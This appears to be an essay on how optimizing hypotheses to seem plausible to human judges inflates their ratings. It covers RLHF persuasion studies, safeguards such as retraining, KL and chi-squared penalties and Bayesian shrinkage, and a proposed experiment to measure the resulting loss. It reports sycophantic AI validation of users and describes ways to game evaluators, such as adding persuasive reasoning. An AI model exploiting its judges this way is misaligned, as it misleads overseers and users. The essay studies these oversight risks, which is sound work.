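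Later studies of persuasion also have mixed results. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured how much a language model changed people's attitudes. Training the model on persuasive examples increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of preference optimization, which trains a model to favor responses marked as preferred in a data set, had no additional effect (−0.01). The researchers didn't preregister the study, and a change in attitude isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, selecting for preferred text evidently doesn't always produce more persuasive text.

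People may also prefer systems that distort their judgment. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, this validation changed how participants judged responsibility and their intentions to repair the situation, yet participants preferred the models that gave it.

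### Sounding right and helping prediction

Barnes replied to Ngo that Z must not only sound right but also help people label the training examples. If the 60-nat trick also misleads people enough to lower the hypothesis's score by 0.01 nats per example, its advantage is gone after 6,000 examples. Wen and colleagues' RLHF setup had no comparable check, because the reward models scored arguments about passages that weren't in their input.

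This protects against tricks that make predictions worse, but not against ones that leave predictions on the training set unchanged. Suppose all the data about an epidemic come from the summer, and two accounts predict the summer cases equally well but differ on how the disease will spread in winter. The false account can contain any amount of persuasive nonsense about winter without fitting the data any worse, so the choice between the accounts depends only on the prior, as it did with the two husky rules.

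The data reduce the number of candidates that can win because of errors in the judge's prior. If a search considers a million hypotheses and 1,000 of them fit equally well and better than all the others, the judge has to use the prior to choose among only those 1,000. If the errors in the prior are unrelated to fit, the table's figure for the winner's error falls from 32.3 nats to 21.5, which is still twice the real advantage.

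A search also makes ties harder to judge than the husky example suggests. Among many rules that rely on the background, the search would tend to find the one that sounds least absurd, perhaps a rule about how a husky's coat makes the lower part of a photo look bright.

### Retraining and second opinions

Barnes's scheme retrains the networks on people's judgments of new candidates, which corrects high scores for hypotheses that people would reject. This works even when hypotheses fit the data equally well, because the correction depends on people's judgments, not the data. But if people overrate a hypothesis, retraining only makes the networks reproduce their mistake more closely.

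Networks may also have weaknesses of their own that a search could exploit. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that when someone disputed language models' answers, the models were less likely to abandon a correct answer than an incorrect one. But they changed their answers more often when the rebuttal contained more reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was correct. A search could raise a hypothesis's score by adding more reasoning to it, and people would have to notice the inflated scores before retraining could help.

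Another option is to have new judges rate the finalists, since they don't share the random errors that helped a hypothesis win the first round. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends examining the most promising options hardest. Suppose half of the error variance in the table is specific to the first judges and half is shared by all judges. The winner of a search through 1,000 candidates scored 32.4 nats above average the first time. New judges would put it at about 21.6 on average, which removes half of the error but still overstates its real advantage of 10.9. They would remove this half even among hypotheses that fit equally well.

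### Limiting the search

Searching through fewer hypotheses leaves fewer chances to select one by mistake. But if the errors follow a bell curve, limiting the search reduces the selected hypothesis's real advantage in the same proportion as its error. Limiting the search is more useful against rare, enormous errors, as the example of the 60-nat trick shows, but choosing the right limit requires knowing how rare those errors are.

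Developers using RLHF usually limit the search by penalizing departures from the original model's behavior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Christiano's fuller version also uses to penalize Z. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not be enough if errors have fat tails. Suppose the original model uses a certain trick once in a million answers, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, although the trick has become 10,000 times as common. If the trick adds 10,000 nats to the score when it appears, the average score rises by 100 nats while the penalty remains tiny.

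A different measure, the chi-squared divergence, penalizes large increases in rare behavior much more heavily, and is about 100 in this example. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that limiting this measure limits how far the score can depart from the truth, provided the two are already correlated. But the limit also keeps the search from finding excellent hypotheses that the original model would almost never produce.

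These limits can reduce the number of hypotheses that fit equally well, or keep the search close to ones people find familiar, but the judge still has to use their prior to choose among those that remain.

### Safety margins

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with a prior expectation, which lowers high estimates. In the model above, this means multiplying each hypothesis's lead over the average by r². B would then correctly rank above A. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions the method uses, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" For judgments of long hypotheses, we would need to know how much their true priors vary and how large people's errors are.

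Statisticians can estimate such quantities when they have results from many similar experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a method that also adjusts the size of the correction for each experiment. Correcting options by different amounts can change which one ranks first. Suppose a short hypothesis scores 10 nats above average, and judges are reliable enough about short hypotheses that 80% of this is real. A long hypothesis scores 15 nats above average, but only a third of that is real. After correction, the short one leads by 8 nats to 5. So this kind of margin can help someone choose between two hypotheses that fit equally well, if they know that judges are less reliable about one of them.

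If the same correction applies to two hypotheses, it can't change which one scores higher, but it shows how little confidence the higher-scoring one deserves. With r at 0.58 and scores that have a standard deviation of 10 nats, a hypothesis that leads a rival by 10 nats has only a 69% chance of being more probable. Reaching 95% would take a lead of about 33 nats. The top two of 1,000 candidates would typically be only about 3 nats apart, which gives the leader a 56% chance of being more probable.

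An overseer could therefore refuse to choose between the two accounts of the epidemic when one's lead over the other is too small. People would then label new cases using both accounts and treat any case on which they disagree as unknown. A few reliable observations from the winter might show which account is right. If nobody can obtain them, some of the questions people wanted the AI's help with will go unanswered.

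### An experiment to measure the loss

An experiment could measure how much accuracy judges lose when hypotheses have been selected to seem plausible to them. Researchers could use old disease outbreaks whose causes investigators eventually confirmed but the judges don't know. A language model could write several ten-page accounts of each outbreak that blame different causes and fit the early case reports equally well. An account would count as right if it named the confirmed cause.

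Judges would first assign probabilities to a random sample of these accounts. Comparing these probabilities with the outcomes would show how well calibrated the judges are and how to correct their later estimates. For example, if 70% of the accounts they put at 80% turn out to be right, the correction would lower later estimates of 80% to 70%.

The researchers would then produce three more groups of accounts:

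1. The highest-rated accounts from a larger set that the model wrote in the same way.
2. Accounts that the model rewrote over many rounds to get higher ratings from the judges.
3. Accounts that the model rewrote in the same way, but with a reward that also depended on how well other people could use them to predict case reports they hadn't seen.

The correction should still work for the first group, because selection alone doesn't change how often accounts with a given rating turn out to be right. It may fail for the second group, because rewriting can give wrong accounts ratings that only good ones used to get. Suppose judges give the second group an average rating of 90%, the correction lowers this to 78%, and only 50% of the accounts turn out to be right. The corrected average is then still 28 percentage points too high, or 1.3 nats in log odds. With 200 unrelated accounts in each group,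 chance could move the share that turn out to be right by about seven percentage points in either direction.

The third group would test Barnes's reply to Ngo. For half of the outbreaks, the unseen reports could come from a period in which the rival causes predict different cases, and for the other half, from a period in which they predict the same cases. If the reply is correct, rewarding prediction should reduce the loss for the first half of the outbreaks. For the second half, rewarding prediction can't favor the right cause over the wrong one, so any loss would show how badly judges do when they can judge only by plausibility.
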